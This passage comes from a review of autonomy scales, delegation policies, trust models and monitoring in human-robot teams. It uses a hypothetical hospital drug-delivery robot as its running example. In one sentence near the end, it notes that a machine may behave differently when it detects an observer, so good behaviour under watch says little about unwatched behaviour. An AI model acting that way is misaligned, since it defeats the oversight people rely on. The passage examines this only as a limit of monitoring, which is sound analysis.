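Bradshaw and colleagues list seven myths about autonomous systems, one of which is that levels of autonomy give a scientific grounding for planning them. One problem is that a level combines properties that can change separately. Frasheri and colleagues describe three dimensions from earlier work by Johnson and others: self-sufficiency, self-directedness and the interdependence of team members. Interdependence is hard when a task cannot succeed without the other party, and soft when the other party's help only improves the result. A warning that a corridor is blocked usually creates a soft interdependence, because a robot that misses the message still reaches its destination, but later.

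A robot's autonomy level may not show a designer why the robot depends on a person. In three hypothetical hospitals, a nurse has to take each drug out of a locked cabinet and hand it to the robot. In Leeds the robot has no arm. In Lyon it has an arm, but a rule forbids it to handle drugs. In Lisbon it has an arm and permission, but the cabinet opens only with a nurse's badge. All three robots get the same low level for this step because a person does it. To do the step itself, the robot needs an arm in Leeds, a new rule in Lyon and a badge in Lisbon. Engineers who were told only to raise the robot by two levels wouldn't know which of these to provide.

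A high level of autonomy on a scale does not show that the machine makes most of the decisions in practice. People may repeatedly override a highly automated system, while a procedure may require them to obey every alert from a system that can only advise. Researchers also disagree about how autonomy affects interaction with people. As Retzer and Niessen report in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), some assume that more autonomy means less interaction, because the robot can work for longer without supervision. Others hold that it allows more frequent and more sophisticated interaction.

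The Knight scale avoids part of this problem by defining autonomy separately from capability, but the proposed measurement still depends on capability. Feng and colleagues describe an "assisted evaluation" in which an agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks alone. If it falls short of a success threshold T, a standby user becomes more involved in each round, first giving approvals and then also advice, until the agent reaches T. The agent's level depends on how much user involvement it needed to reach T.

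Suppose the developers install a better AI model in the agent and leave its rules for consulting the user unchanged. If the agent used to need advice to reach T and can now reach it with approvals alone, its measured level rises from 3 to 4 solely because it is more capable. Choosing a lower threshold T can also raise the measured level of the same agent.

### Policies for permitted and obligated actions

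*Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw et al., 2004) instead describes an agent's situation with sets of actions. Possible actions are those the agent can perform, alone or with help. Permitted actions are those it may perform, and obligated actions are those it must perform.

We call these sets Pos, Per and Obl. The robot's real choices lie in Pos ∩ Per. If the robot in Leeds had permission to open the cabinet, that action would be in Per but not in Pos, so the permission would have no effect until someone fitted an arm. For the robot in Lyon, opening the cabinet is in Pos but not in Per. In Lisbon the action is in both sets, but the robot needs help to do it. Obl should lie within Pos ∩ Per, because otherwise someone has required the robot to do something impossible or forbidden. A designer can check for such faults by comparing the sets.

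KAoS, a software framework that Bradshaw and his collaborators developed, turns permissions and obligations into policies that a computer can enforce. An authorisation policy permits or forbids a class of actions for a class of agents under stated conditions. An obligation policy requires an action when a given event occurs, or waives such a requirement. Policies have priorities, which help settle conflicts. Separate software intercepts actions and blocks those the policies forbid, so enforcement does not depend on the agent's own reasoning. Permission tokens for AI agents apply a similar principle to tools and data.

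A hospital might write these four policies for its robot:

1. The robot may not select a substitute drug (priority 1).
2. The robot may select a substitute from the ward's approved list if the nurse has not answered a question about it for ten minutes (priority 2).
3. When a shelf is empty, the robot must notify the nurse who requested the drug and ask about a substitute.
4. After a delivery, the robot must scan the label and send the result to the nurse.

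When the robot finds the shelf empty at 13:45, policy 3 requires it to send a message. Until 13:55, policy 1 leaves the choice of a substitute to the nurse. If she hasn't answered by then, policy 2 overrides policy 1 and permits, but does not require, the robot to take a drug from the approved list. Policy 4 assigns a check to the robot, and the hospital could add another policy that lets the robot begin restocking without a request. Policies can therefore cover checking and initiative, which the ten-level scale omits.

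Adjusting autonomy in this system means changing particular policies. An extension called Kaa adds a central agent that overrides and adjusts policies during operation. Frasheri and colleagues write that this agent brings in a human when it cannot reach a decision. They also mention predictability as one reason for regulating agents with policies, since it makes coordination easier.

Policies work best when software can recognise the actions they cover. A command to unlock a cabinet is easy to intercept, but "Do not disturb patients unnecessarily" is much harder to enforce because the system must first classify each movement and sound as necessary or not. Policies also can't supply a missing capability, and a nurse may find several hundred of them harder to understand than a single autonomy level. Policies control what each party may and must do, but a designer still has to work out where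 people and machines need each other's help.

### Tables of who can do and who can support

Johnson and colleagues proposed a method for supporting interdependence in joint activity in *Coactive Design* (2014). The designer identifies the interdependencies, designs a mechanism to support each one, and then analyses how these mechanisms affect the existing relationships. The main tool for the first step is an interdependence analysis table. It lists the subtasks and the capacities each requires, and uses colours to show how well each team member could perform the subtask and what support the others could give. Support may be impossible, required, or merely helpful because it makes the work more reliable or efficient.

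Each interdependence determines what team members must be able to observe, predict and direct in one another. To choose a substitute, the nurse must be able to see what the pharmacy has in stock, know how long the robot will wait for her answer, and tell it which drug to take. A designer who only set the decision at level 3, where the computer narrows the options, could easily overlook the waiting time.

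The original table covers capacities, but Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) argue in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* that a team member also needs the willingness to take on a role and external conditions that allow it. They take these categories from models of trust by Falcone, Castelfranchi and others. An earlier extension by Johnson and Bradshaw added trust as a single dimension and applied it only to the performer, the team member who does most of the work. ITA splits trustworthiness into competence, willingness and external factors, and also considers the supporter's role.

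Willingness can depend on the role. A person may be willing to carry a light object alone but not with a robot, yet welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. The framework also treats machines as agents with intentions. For the hospital robot, willingness can simply mean that its scheduling software will accept the job and keep it in the queue. External factors include permissions, so the framework can represent decisions that a machine is able to make but should not.

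The following table applies these categories to the four aspects of the drug delivery. The entries are hypothetical.

| Subtask | Performer | Competence | Willingness | External factors | Support from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the drug | Robot | Reliable in every corridor | Accepts the job if the battery is above 20% | Needs a working lift | Helpful: nurse can have a bed moved |
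| Carry the drug | Nurse | Reliable | Low; she would have to leave her patients | No colleague to cover for her | None |
| Choose the route | Robot | Detects blocked corridors on the way | Accepts | May use every public corridor | Helpful: nurse can report a planned closure |
| Choose the route | Nurse | Knows the building but not the current obstacles | Low for routine trips | Must be near a screen | Helpful: robot can report obstacles |
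| Choose a substitute | Robot | Knows the stock but not the patient's allergies | Accepts | Hospital rule forbids it | Required: nurse must decide |
| Choose a substitute | Nurse | Knows the allergies but not the stock | High | Robot must reach her before 14:00 | Required: robot must report the stock |
| Check the delivery | Robot | Reads labels, with occasional errors | Accepts | Cabinet must be open | Helpful: nurse can catch a misread label |
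| Check the delivery | Nurse | Reliable | High for drugs, low for gloves | Often busy at 14:00 | Helpful: robot can announce its arrival |

Carrying the drug and choosing the route involve only soft interdependence, so the robot can do both with occasional help from the nurse. Choosing a substitute involves hard interdependence whoever does it, because the robot has the stock data and the nurse knows the allergies. The hospital therefore needs a reliable channel between them more urgently than it needs a more capable robot. Either of them could do the check, but the nurse is not equally willing to delegate it for drugs and for gloves, which suggests that she should check drugs and the robot should check gloves.

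The table also shows specifically what adjustable autonomy can adjust. If the nurse goes into an emergency at 13:50, her external factors change for the substitute and the check. The hospital can then redirect the robot's question to another nurse and leave the other arrangements as they are. Neither the table nor the policies specify how closely competence must match the task before the delegator should rely on the match, which is a question about degrees of trust.

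Specifying this much detail takes work. With two team members, two roles and three dimensions of trustworthiness, each subtask can require up to twelve judgments, or 48 for this short delivery. Centeio Jorge and colleagues report a trade-off between usefulness and effort in their evaluation, for which they held two interviews with two participants each and a focus group of five experts, using a search-and-rescue scenario. They concluded that the framework had potential as a tool for making decisions and for communicating among teammates. Because the evaluation relied on the opinions of nine people, it can't show that teams designed this way perform better.

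### Which uses of scales survive

The main advantage of a scale is that people can understand it quickly. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. Retzer and Niessen used the ten levels and the four functions to categorise what 20 workers in hospitality, prototype manufacturing and care expected from future robots. This let them describe the expectations of a cafeteria worker and a mechanical engineer in the same terms, though the two had quite different machines in mind. Their results also suggest that no single level suits a robot everywhere, because its autonomy needs to be tuned to its context and task.

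This use still works if the speaker names the decision. A new nurse who hears "The robot is at level 5 for substitutes" learns that it will wait for her approval. Without "for substitutes", the statement could mislead her about who chooses the route.

Scales are also useful for comparing conditions within a single task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with several levels of automation in a dynamic control task. Automation research had traditionally assigned a task either to the human or to the machine, and intermediate levels were expected to keep operators more involved. When an experimenter keeps the task, the checks and the right to start an action the same, a level can specify the remaining difference between two conditions. The number loses this meaning in comparisons across different tasks, such as between a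 level 6 aircraft and a level 6 hospital robot.

The argument for using autonomy levels in regulation is that rules need categories. In a policy brief, the think tank interface calls an autonomy-based classification a useful first step towards legal categories for AI agents and suitable liability frameworks. It cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which it says shifts liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle reaches certain levels of autonomy. The brief recommends a similar shift for AI agents because high autonomy significantly limits the user's control. On this reasoning, liability should depend on how much control the user had, which a level indicates only roughly.

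Feng and colleagues propose a different legal use, a certificate that sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that it behaves at a particular level and no higher. An independent body would test the agent before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover only a given set of technical specifications and a given environment, so a new tool could invalidate it. This precaution is sensible because a new tool can greatly change what an agent does at the same level.

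The discussion by Feng and colleagues also shows why capping an agent's autonomy level isn't a sufficient safeguard. A level 5 agent that can earn revenue by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after a simple approval. Feng and colleagues also list rubber-stamping by inattentive users as an open problem at level 4.

Autonomy levels can help a regulator decide which systems to examine first, but they are a poor basis for the detailed rule, which should name the decision and the person who can stop it. For the hospital robot, "no autonomy above level 4" would be a weaker rule than "a nurse who has seen the patient's allergies must choose any substitute drug".

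## How degrees of trust select a level of delegation

A nurse who knows which decisions she could leave to a robot still has to choose which ones to delegate. Falcone and Castelfranchi propose that she base this choice on how much she trusts the robot, separately for each aspect of the task. To do this, she needs a way to estimate her trust and a threshold the estimate must reach before she delegates.

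### The beliefs that make up trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS*, analysed trust into specific beliefs and goals and derived a degree of trust from them ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems). Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, list seven beliefs that a delegator A may hold about a delegatee B:

- **Competence:** B can produce the result.
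- **Disposition:** B will actually do what A needs.
- **Dependence:** A needs B for this, or is at least better off relying on B.
- **Fulfilment:** the result will come about.
- **Willingness:** B has decided to act and intends to.
- **Persistence:** B will not abandon the intention, for example because of a conflicting goal.
- **Self-confidence:** B knows that it can do the task.

For a delegatee that has intentions, disposition consists of willingness and persistence. The hospital robot can be called willing once its scheduling software accepts a job, and persistent if a later request from the emergency department won't push that job down the queue. Self-confidence corresponds to the robot's estimate of its own reliability, or self-trust.

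The nurse can expect the drug to arrive even if she has little trust in the robot, because her expectation also depends on the lifts, the corridors and the pharmacy's stock. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore separate internal trust, which concerns the delegatee's competence and disposition, from external trust, which concerns the opportunities and obstacles around it. A delegator needs less internal trust when conditions are safe and reliable, and can accept worse conditions if internal trust is strong.

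Suppose a robot in one hospital performs its part correctly 90% of the time, and conditions there, such as whether the lifts work, allow success 70% of the time. In a second hospital, the two figures are reversed. If performance and conditions are independent, both robots succeed 63% of the time. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a delegator might still rely on one robot and not the other, since people differ in how they react to weak internal trust, meaning weak trust in the robot itself. The first hospital should repair its lifts, while the second should improve its robot.

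This bears on a dispute about whether trust is anything more than a probability. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the word adds nothing to an analysis of risk in commerce. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only the subjective probability that someone will perform, but they reply that this probability must itself be based on something. In their example, a father worried about the young man walking his daughter home asks his son about the man's character and upbringing. He doesn't ask for the probability of an assault, and he ignores the colour of the man's car. A theory that starts from the probability can't explain which information is relevant or what would change the probability.

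Their argument is convincing about how people form and influence expectations, but it leaves open whether a delegator with a good enough record of past results needs the parts. In *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness*, Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues (2005) compared three kinds of simulated delegator: one chose delegatees at random, one used only their past performance, and one modelled their ability, their motivation and the effect of the environment. The third kind did best in the experiments. These simulations do not show how accurately a nurse or a hospital could estimate the same features.

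### From a degree of trust to a decision

The formula in Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2000 paper multiplies the strengths of the relevant beliefs. Writing DoT for the degree of trust and DoC for the degree of credibility that A assigns to a belief, it is

DoT(A, B, τ) = DoC(opportunity) × DoC(ability) × DoC(will do),

where, for a delegatee with intentions,

DoC(will do) = DoC(intends) × DoC(persists).

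All the values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the nurse gives 0.95 to the belief that conditions will allow the delivery, 0.98 to the belief that the robot can make it, 0.99 to the belief that the robot has accepted the job, and 0.95 to the belief that it will see the job through. Her degree of trust is the product of these four values, about 0.88. Several fairly strong beliefs can therefore produce only moderate trust. If all four values were equal, each would have to be about 0.95 for the product to reach 0.8.

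The formula has no separate factors for dependence, fulfilment or self-confidence. Fulfilment is close to what the product estimates, and dependence matters when the delegator compares delegation with the alternatives. The formula leaves out self-confidence, although the paper notes that it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself.

Trust has degrees because beliefs do, but the decision to delegate a given task is binary, since the nurse either sends the robot or doesn't. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this point against the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who had confined trust to cases where the possible loss exceeds the possible gain. They hold that even a small risk calls for some trust and a larger risk calls for more, so the delegator needs a threshold of trust that rises with the risk.

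The 1998 paper used the degree of trust as the basis for a rational decision to delegate or not. The simplest such decision compares expected utilities. Let U₊ be the value of a successful delegation, U₋ the value of a failed one, and U₀ the value to the delegator of doing the task itself. With degree of trust t, treated as a probability, delegation is better when

t · U₊ + (1 − t) · U₋ > U₀,

which rearranges to

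t > (U₀ − U₋) / (U₊ − U₋).

Suppose success is worth 10, failure is worth −20, and the nurse doing the task herself is worth 4, because she would do it well but lose time with her patients. The threshold is (4 + 20) / (10 + 20) = 0.8. It would fall to about 0.45 if failure were worth −1, and rise to about 0.97 if failure were worth −200.

Small errors in trust near the threshold matter little. Delegating is worth 3.7 at a trust of 0.79 and 4.3 at 0.81, while the alternative is worth 4, so a nurse who mistakes one trust level for the other loses only 0.3. A large overestimate of trust leads to a much larger loss.

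Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, describe trust as a game with a similar structure. The truster gains G if the trustee delivers, loses R if it defects, and gets 0 by not trusting. Trusting has the higher expected utility when the probability of success exceeds R / (G + R). Relative to the 4 points the nurse can secure by herself, success gains her 6 and failure loses her 24, so the threshold is again 24 / 30 = 0.8. The trustee gets Z for delivering and W for defecting, so its temptation to defect is W − Z. A delegator who can reduce this difference may make the trustee more likely to deliver without changing its skills.

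Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule combines expected utility with a threshold of acceptable damage. A delegator may reject an option whose worst outcome is intolerable, however unlikely that outcome and however large the possible gain. For example, a hospital could decide that no robot may choose a substitute drug if a mistake could kill the patient. A hospital that considered only expected utility would let the robot choose once it became reliable enough.

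### How separate aspects select the kind of delegation

The nurse can now apply the 0.8 threshold to different aspects of the delivery. Suppose she gives each aspect the same three payoffs, and her trust is 0.95 in the robot's driving, 0.7 in its choice of route and 0.6 in its checking of its own delivery.

| Aspect | Degree of trust | Value if the robot does it | Value if the nurse does it | Decision |
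|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.95 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 4 | Delegate |
| Choosing the route | 0.7 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 4 | Keep |
| Checking the delivery | 0.6 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 4 | Keep |

Three yes-or-no decisions together set the level of delegation. She delegates only the driving, so she tells the robot "Drive this route with this box now", which gives it executive autonomy. If her trust in its choice of route rose to 0.85, delegating that choice would be worth 5.5, and she could say "Get this drug to the ward by 14:00", which would give the robot planning autonomy.

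Falcone and Castelfranchi wrote in 1999 that an "articulated trust" determines the level and kind of delegation. They held that open delegation presupposes trust in several specific abilities of the delegatee: finding or building a plan, choosing among plans, persisting in carrying one out, securing the resources and conditions it needs, and controlling its own performance. If a nurse averaged her three degrees of trust in the robot, she would get 0.75 and delegate nothing, even though the robot drives very well.

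Errors in trust lead to errors in the level of delegation. Castelfranchi and Falcone say the effects of over-confidence include too little control and delegation that is too open. They associate insufficient confidence with over-specified tasks, excessive checks, and rules that prevent the delegatee from using its local knowledge. Over-confidence can arise in two ways. A nurse may think that the robot chooses good routes 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%, or she may know the true figure and accept too much risk. Information about past deliveries would help only in the first case.

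A delegator can also collect too much evidence. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that she should stop when the effort of getting another piece of evidence outweighs its value to the decision. Suppose the nurse's 0.7 for route choice reflects a two-thirds chance that the robot's map is current, in which case it succeeds 95% of the time, and a one-third chance that the map is old, in which case it succeeds 20% of the time. If she checks the map's version, she can delegate when it is current, for an expected payoff of 8.5, and choose the route herself when it is old, for 4. She would then average 7, compared with 4 if she doesn't check, so the information is worth up to 3. If she already knew that the map was current and that the robot succeeded 70% of the time with it, checking would be worth nothing.

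Both situations have the same degree of trust but call for different next steps. The formula does not show this difference because the credibility of a belief combines the probability of the fact with the delegator's confidence in the belief.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Multiplying the beliefs is correct only if their degrees of credibility are independent, an assumption that Castelfranchi and Falcone state. Suppose opportunity, ability and disposition each have a probability of 0.9. Their product is 0.73, which is below the nurse's threshold. But suppose all three fail together, on the one day in ten when builders switch off the power to the pharmacy wing. The lift stops, the robot loses its navigation beacons, and its scheduler rejects the job because the battery is low. Everything works on the other days, so the true probability of success is 0.9 and she should delegate. If the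 three failures always happened on different days, the probability would be 0.7.

The same paper notes that someone who trusts a delegatee's internal powers also trusts it to create opportunities and deal with external problems, which is a reason to doubt that the factors are independent. A capable robot finds another lift when one is unavailable, so its ability affects which conditions count as bad. The usual fix is to estimate each factor given the ones before it, starting with how likely conditions are to be good, then how likely the robot is to be able to deliver in good conditions, and so on. The product of these conditional probabilities is always valid, but a nurse will find them harder to judge.

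The payoffs for one aspect can also depend on who handles another. The table set the penalty for any failure at 20, even though the nurse had kept the checking for herself. If she looks in the cabinet at 13:50 and finds no drug, she can borrow a box from the next ward, so the penalty for a bad route is perhaps 2. The threshold for delegating the route then falls from 0.8 to (4 + 2) / (10 + 2) = 0.5, and the robot's 0.7 is enough. Delegating the route is worth 7 − 0.6 = 6.4, compared with 4 for choosing it herself. The table gave the wrong answer because its threshold for the route did not depend on who would check.

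It is more reliable to compare complete arrangements, each of which assigns every aspect to either the nurse or the robot. Three aspects give eight arrangements, which is manageable, but ten give 1,024. A weaker version of Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim still holds. Trust in each aspect affects the choice of delegation, but the choice also depends on the other aspects and the payoffs.

Comparing a degree of trust with 0.8 makes sense only if the degree is a probability of success. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed models that estimate a person's trust from such inputs as the robot's failures, how often the person intervenes, muscle fatigue and heart rate. They concluded that most models suit one form of interaction or one kind of robot, so nobody can compare them, and that there was no scale for evaluating their accuracy.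 A score of 0.7 may therefore mean different things in an evacuation model and a factory model. Before using either score in the threshold formula, someone would have to check how often robots with that score succeed.

### Logics of trust and models of capability

Several researchers have formalised the same theory without reducing it to a product. Andreas Herzig, Emiliano Lorini and their colleagues used modal logic, which adds operators such as "A believes that" and "A has the goal that" to ordinary logic. In a paper that draws heavily on Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues object that representing trust and reputation as numbers loses important properties of both. They instead build both concepts from the same cognitive primitives, including goals and capabilities.

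In outline, A trusts B to do α for the sake of g when

Goal_A(g) ∧ Bel_A(B can do α ∧ α brings about g ∧ B intends to do α).

In a logic of this kind, if we assume that agents do what they can and intend to do, and that people believe the consequences of their beliefs, we can prove that a nurse who trusts the robot to carry the drug also believes that the drug will arrive. If she doesn't believe it will arrive, she lacks at least one of the other beliefs in the trust formula. The logic can also distinguish not believing that the robot will deliver from believing that it won't. A nurse on her first day has no view of the robot, whereas a colleague may have seen it fail every night this week, and a single low number could represent either case.

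In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini formalise a truster's expectations about opportunity, ability and willingness, as well as distrust, mistrust and lack of trust. Their logic distinguishes plausible from certain beliefs and ranks formulas by how possible they are, and the chapter ends with a concept of comparative trust. Such an ordering could show that the nurse trusts the robot's driving more than its choice of route, but not whether either is trustworthy enough to delegate, because that depends on how much is at stake.

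*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019), by Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and Maciej Olejnik, extends a standard logic for probabilities over time with beliefs, goals and intentions, and with operators for competence, disposition and dependence. The logic can attach numbers to trust, as in the statement "the nurse will eventually trust the robot, with probability at least 0.8, to complete the delivery". In principle, software could check this statement against a model of the hospital in which actions have random outcomes. The general checking problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every instance of it, but the paper identifies restricted versions that a program can solve, some of them efficiently. A designer who wants a guarantee must therefore use one of these restricted versions.

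Work on "artificial trust" instead models how much a robot should trust a person or another robot. Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-Directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe each task by the capabilities it requires and each agent by a probability distribution over the capabilities it may have. Trust is high when the agent's capabilities probably exceed the requirements. In a simplified version, suppose the robot believes that a porter's skill at reading labels is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A task that requires 0.6 gives a trust value of 0.75, and one that requires 0.8 gives 0.25. The robot can therefore use the model to estimate trust for a task the porter has never done, which it could not do from a record of successes on other tasks alone.

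*Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali et al., 2022) uses this kind of trust to divide work. Its method gives each task to the agent with the highest expected total reward, which takes account of trust, the reward for the task and the cost of using that agent. If success is worth 10, a porter with a trust of 0.9 and a cost of 3 has an expected total reward of 6, while a robot with a trust of 0.75 and a cost of 1 has one of 6.5, so the robot gets the task despite being less reliable. In simulations with one human and one robot, the method earned more reward than the alternatives it was compared with. Unlike the modal logics, it computes an allocation directly. But a model whose only dimensions are capabilities leaves out willingness and persistence, so it would rate a skilled but unwilling porter the same as a skilled and eager one.

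### An experiment on trust and delegation

All these formalisms describe how a delegator could reason. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) studied how people's trust in a robot relates to how much they say they would delegate to it. They recruited 500 Italian speakers online in July 2024 and excluded 127, mostly for answering too quickly or failing an attention check, leaving 373. On a web page, each participant chose the moves, one at a time, for the humanoid robot NAO to build a tower of four coloured blocks. Each choice started a video of the robot pressing a button that moved the block in a virtual workspace.

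The experiment varied three features of the robot, with different participants in each of the eight combinations:

- A competent robot completed the tower, and an incompetent one failed to.
- A robot without autonomy made only the requested moves. An autonomous one also made moves that nobody had requested, such as placing the next block.
- An agreeable robot stood up, gestured, kept eye contact and said things like "It's great working together!" A disagreeable robot stayed seated, spoke more slowly and complained that moving the pieces was boring.

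Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 1 to 6. Four items measured cognitive trust, which concerns the robot's capability and reliability, and four measured affective trust, which concerns feelings towards it. A single item then measured delegation by asking participants to imagine another tower and choose one of five levels of guidance, from specifying none of the moves to specifying all four. This is a neat measure of how open a delegation is, but it records only what participants said they would do, and their choice had no consequences for them.

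Competence had by far the largest effect on cognitive trust, with a mean of 4.61 for the competent robot and 2.96 for the incompetent one. Neither autonomy nor personality had a significant effect by itself, but a competent robot received somewhat more cognitive trust when it was autonomous (4.77 against 4.45). Affective trust depended on both personality (4.01 for the agreeable robot, 2.95 for the disagreeable one) and competence (3.86 against 3.10). Cantucci and colleagues report that autonomy increased affective trust in the disagreeable robot, but their means, as labelled, show a decrease, so the direction is uncertain.

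The delegation score also rose with the robot's competence, from 2.64 to 3.91. Cantucci and colleagues interpret this as more delegation to the competent robot. But they describe a scale on which 5 means full control by the user, so a higher score should mean less delegation. They probably reversed the scale before the analysis, since their interpretation fits the rest of the results, but they don't mention doing so. The following figures use their interpretation.

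Neither autonomy nor personality had a significant overall effect on delegation, though both mattered in combination. When the robot was agreeable, autonomy increased delegation to a competent robot (4.15 against 3.27) and reduced delegation to an incompetent one (2.16 against 3.03). The theory would predict this, because initiative is useful in a delegatee that makes good choices and harmful in one that makes bad ones.

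When the robot was disagreeable, its autonomy made no significant difference. Cantucci and colleagues say that its competence didn't influence participants either, but this is inconsistent with the means they report. Participants were evidently willing to delegate to a competent robot even when it was disagreeable. With competence, the score rose from 2.76 to 4.12 for a disagreeable autonomous robot and from 2.25 to 4.10 for a disagreeable non-autonomous one. Each difference is more than four times its standard error, as calculated from the reported errors.

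A further analysis estimated how much of the effect of competence on delegation passed through trust. Competence raised the delegation score by about 1.29 in total, of which 0.59 went through cognitive trust and 0.70 did not. Affective trust made no detectable difference. These results support the theory's basic link from beliefs about a delegatee to delegation, but less than half of the effect passed through trust as the questionnaire measured it. All the predictors together explained only 18.3% of the variation in delegation. Differences in what participants had to gain or lose could account for some of the rest, but the experiment did not vary the payoffs, so it can't test whether people use a threshold.

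The experiment also provides little evidence about disposition. The disagreeable robot sounded unwilling but still acted on its instructions. The cognitive trust items covered competence, decision-making, task alignment and adherence to instructions, but not whether the robot wanted to help or would keep going. A robot that complained and then abandoned the tower after two blocks would be a better test of beliefs about willingness and persistence.

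## Monitoring and intervention while the task is under way

If a nurse's trust in a robot's choice of route is 0.7, just short of the 0.8 she requires, she can still leave the choice to the robot and watch how the errand goes. *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2002) divides this kind of control into feedback on how the task is going and intervention to change its course.

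The nurse can adjust the robot's autonomy during the errand only if she gets feedback in time and has a way to send the robot instructions. If the robot reports an empty shelf at 13:58, she learns of the problem too late to act. If she sees on a corridor camera at 13:40 that the robot is heading for the wrong building, she has time to act but can't redirect it unless she can send it an instruction. In both cases the robot keeps the autonomy it had at 13:30. Feedback is useful only if it arrives while an intervention could still work. If the drug is due at 14:00 and getting a substitute to the ward takes ten minutes, the report of an empty shelf must arrive by 13:50.

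### Kinds of intervention and the timing of feedback

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of intervention:

- **Stopping:** the nurse cancels the errand.
- **Substitution:** she takes over part or all of the task, for example by walking to the pharmacy.
- **Correction:** she changes the task, for example by asking for a different drug.
- **Tighter or looser specification:** she keeps the task but constrains it more or less, as with "Use the north lift" or "Use any lift".
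- **Repair:** she leaves the task as it is and adds an action it needs, such as asking a porter to move a bed out of the corridor.

Only some of these interventions change the robot's autonomy. Tighter specification reduces it and looser specification increases it. Substitution removes the decisions that belong to the part of the task the nurse takes over. A correction may leave the robot with as much discretion as before, and a repair normally does. A nurse who responds to a blocked corridor by prescribing every later route reduces the robot's autonomy unnecessarily, because a porter could have quickly solved the problem.

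Feedback can come at fixed intervals or at particular phases of the task. For example, the robot could report every ten minutes, whatever it is doing, or it could report when it reaches the pharmacy, when it has loaded the drug and when it leaves the lift.

Suppose the errand lasts from 13:30 to 14:00, a failure is equally likely at any moment, and any remedy takes ten minutes. Reports at 13:40 and 13:50 reveal two-thirds of failures in time. A report every fifteen minutes reveals only half in time, because the one at 14:00 is too late. Reports every minute reveal no more than two-thirds in time, since a remedy started after 13:50 would finish after 14:00. To catch more failures in time, the hospital would need a faster remedy, such as a spare box on the next ward.

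Phased reports are more efficient when failures cluster in one phase. If most failures are empty shelves, one report from the pharmacy catches most of them as they happen. But a robot stuck between two phases sends no report, and the nurse may assume it is making progress. Giving each phase a deadline solves this, because a missing report then counts as a warning.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 empirical studies of people working with AI, gives some general support for organising adjustment around phases. It concluded that human-AI teams work best when, among other things, users can adjust autonomy and delegation across task phases. The review did not formally appraise the quality of each study or isolate the effect of phased adjustment.

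### How control opposes trust and completes it

In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a delegator who checks on a delegatee lacks only a narrow kind of trust, which they call trust in the delegatee. Relying on someone requires a broader, "global" trust that the goal will be reached. Control increases this global trust while reducing the need for trust in the delegatee. The nurse who trusts the robot's route-finding at only 0.7 may still be confident that the drug will arrive, because she can step in.

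The nurse's added confidence depends on her also trusting that the camera works, that whoever is watching pays attention, and that the robot will accept an instruction. If a colleague watches instead of her, she has partly replaced trust in the robot with trust in the colleague.

*Trust and control* also distinguishes two functions of control. "Pushing or influencing" control aims to prevent violations or mistakes. Control for "safety, correction, or adjustment" aims to prevent failure or damage after a violation or mistake has occurred. The pharmacist's inspection of a porter's trolley can serve the first function if the porter loads it more carefully because he expects the inspection. It serves the second if the pharmacist finds a wrong box and replaces it.

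Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control may increase trust in a delegatee by making it more willing or more effective, but may also make it less reliable. For example, a porter who resents a pharmacist's inspections might stop checking his own work because he expects the pharmacist to check it.

An ordinary delivery robot drives no better when someone is watching, so monitoring helps only by letting someone correct it. Monitoring could make the robot's performance slightly worse if it had to stop at every floor for an inspection. Monitoring can also influence the people responsible for the machine, such as a supplier who knows that the hospital logs every late delivery. It can influence a machine that learns from feedback, or one whose behaviour depends on whether it detects an observer. In that last case, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that the machine will behave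 well unobserved.

### What monitoring is worth

Let p be the probability that the robot succeeds without help, d the probability that the nurse detects a failure in time, and r the probability that her intervention then achieves the goal. The goal is reached either because the robot succeeds or because it fails, she notices and the remedy works:

q = p + (1 − p) · d · r.

With p = 0.7, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, q is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.916. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, p is the nurse's trust in the robot and q is her global trust in the outcome, and only q exceeds her threshold.

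With the earlier payoffs of 10 for success, −20 for failure and 4 for doing the job herself, monitored delegation is worth 10 × 0.916 − 20 × 0.084 = 7.48 before she deducts anything for monitoring. This is 3.48 more than doing the job herself, so monitored delegation is better if the deduction is less than 3.48. Unmonitored delegation was worth only 1.

Monitoring is worth most when the delegator would do equally well by delegating without monitoring or doing the job herself. If d and r stay the same, this happens at p = 0.8, where monitoring is worth 4.32. At p = 0.95 it is worth 1.08, because the robot rarely fails. At p = 0.3 it is worth only 0.12, because delegating with monitoring is barely better than doing the job herself.

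The formula rests on several assumptions:

1. The task either succeeds or fails, and a rescued delivery is as good as any other.
2. The nurse gets one chance to rescue the task, and r already allows for how late she notices the problem.
3. Watching does not change p.
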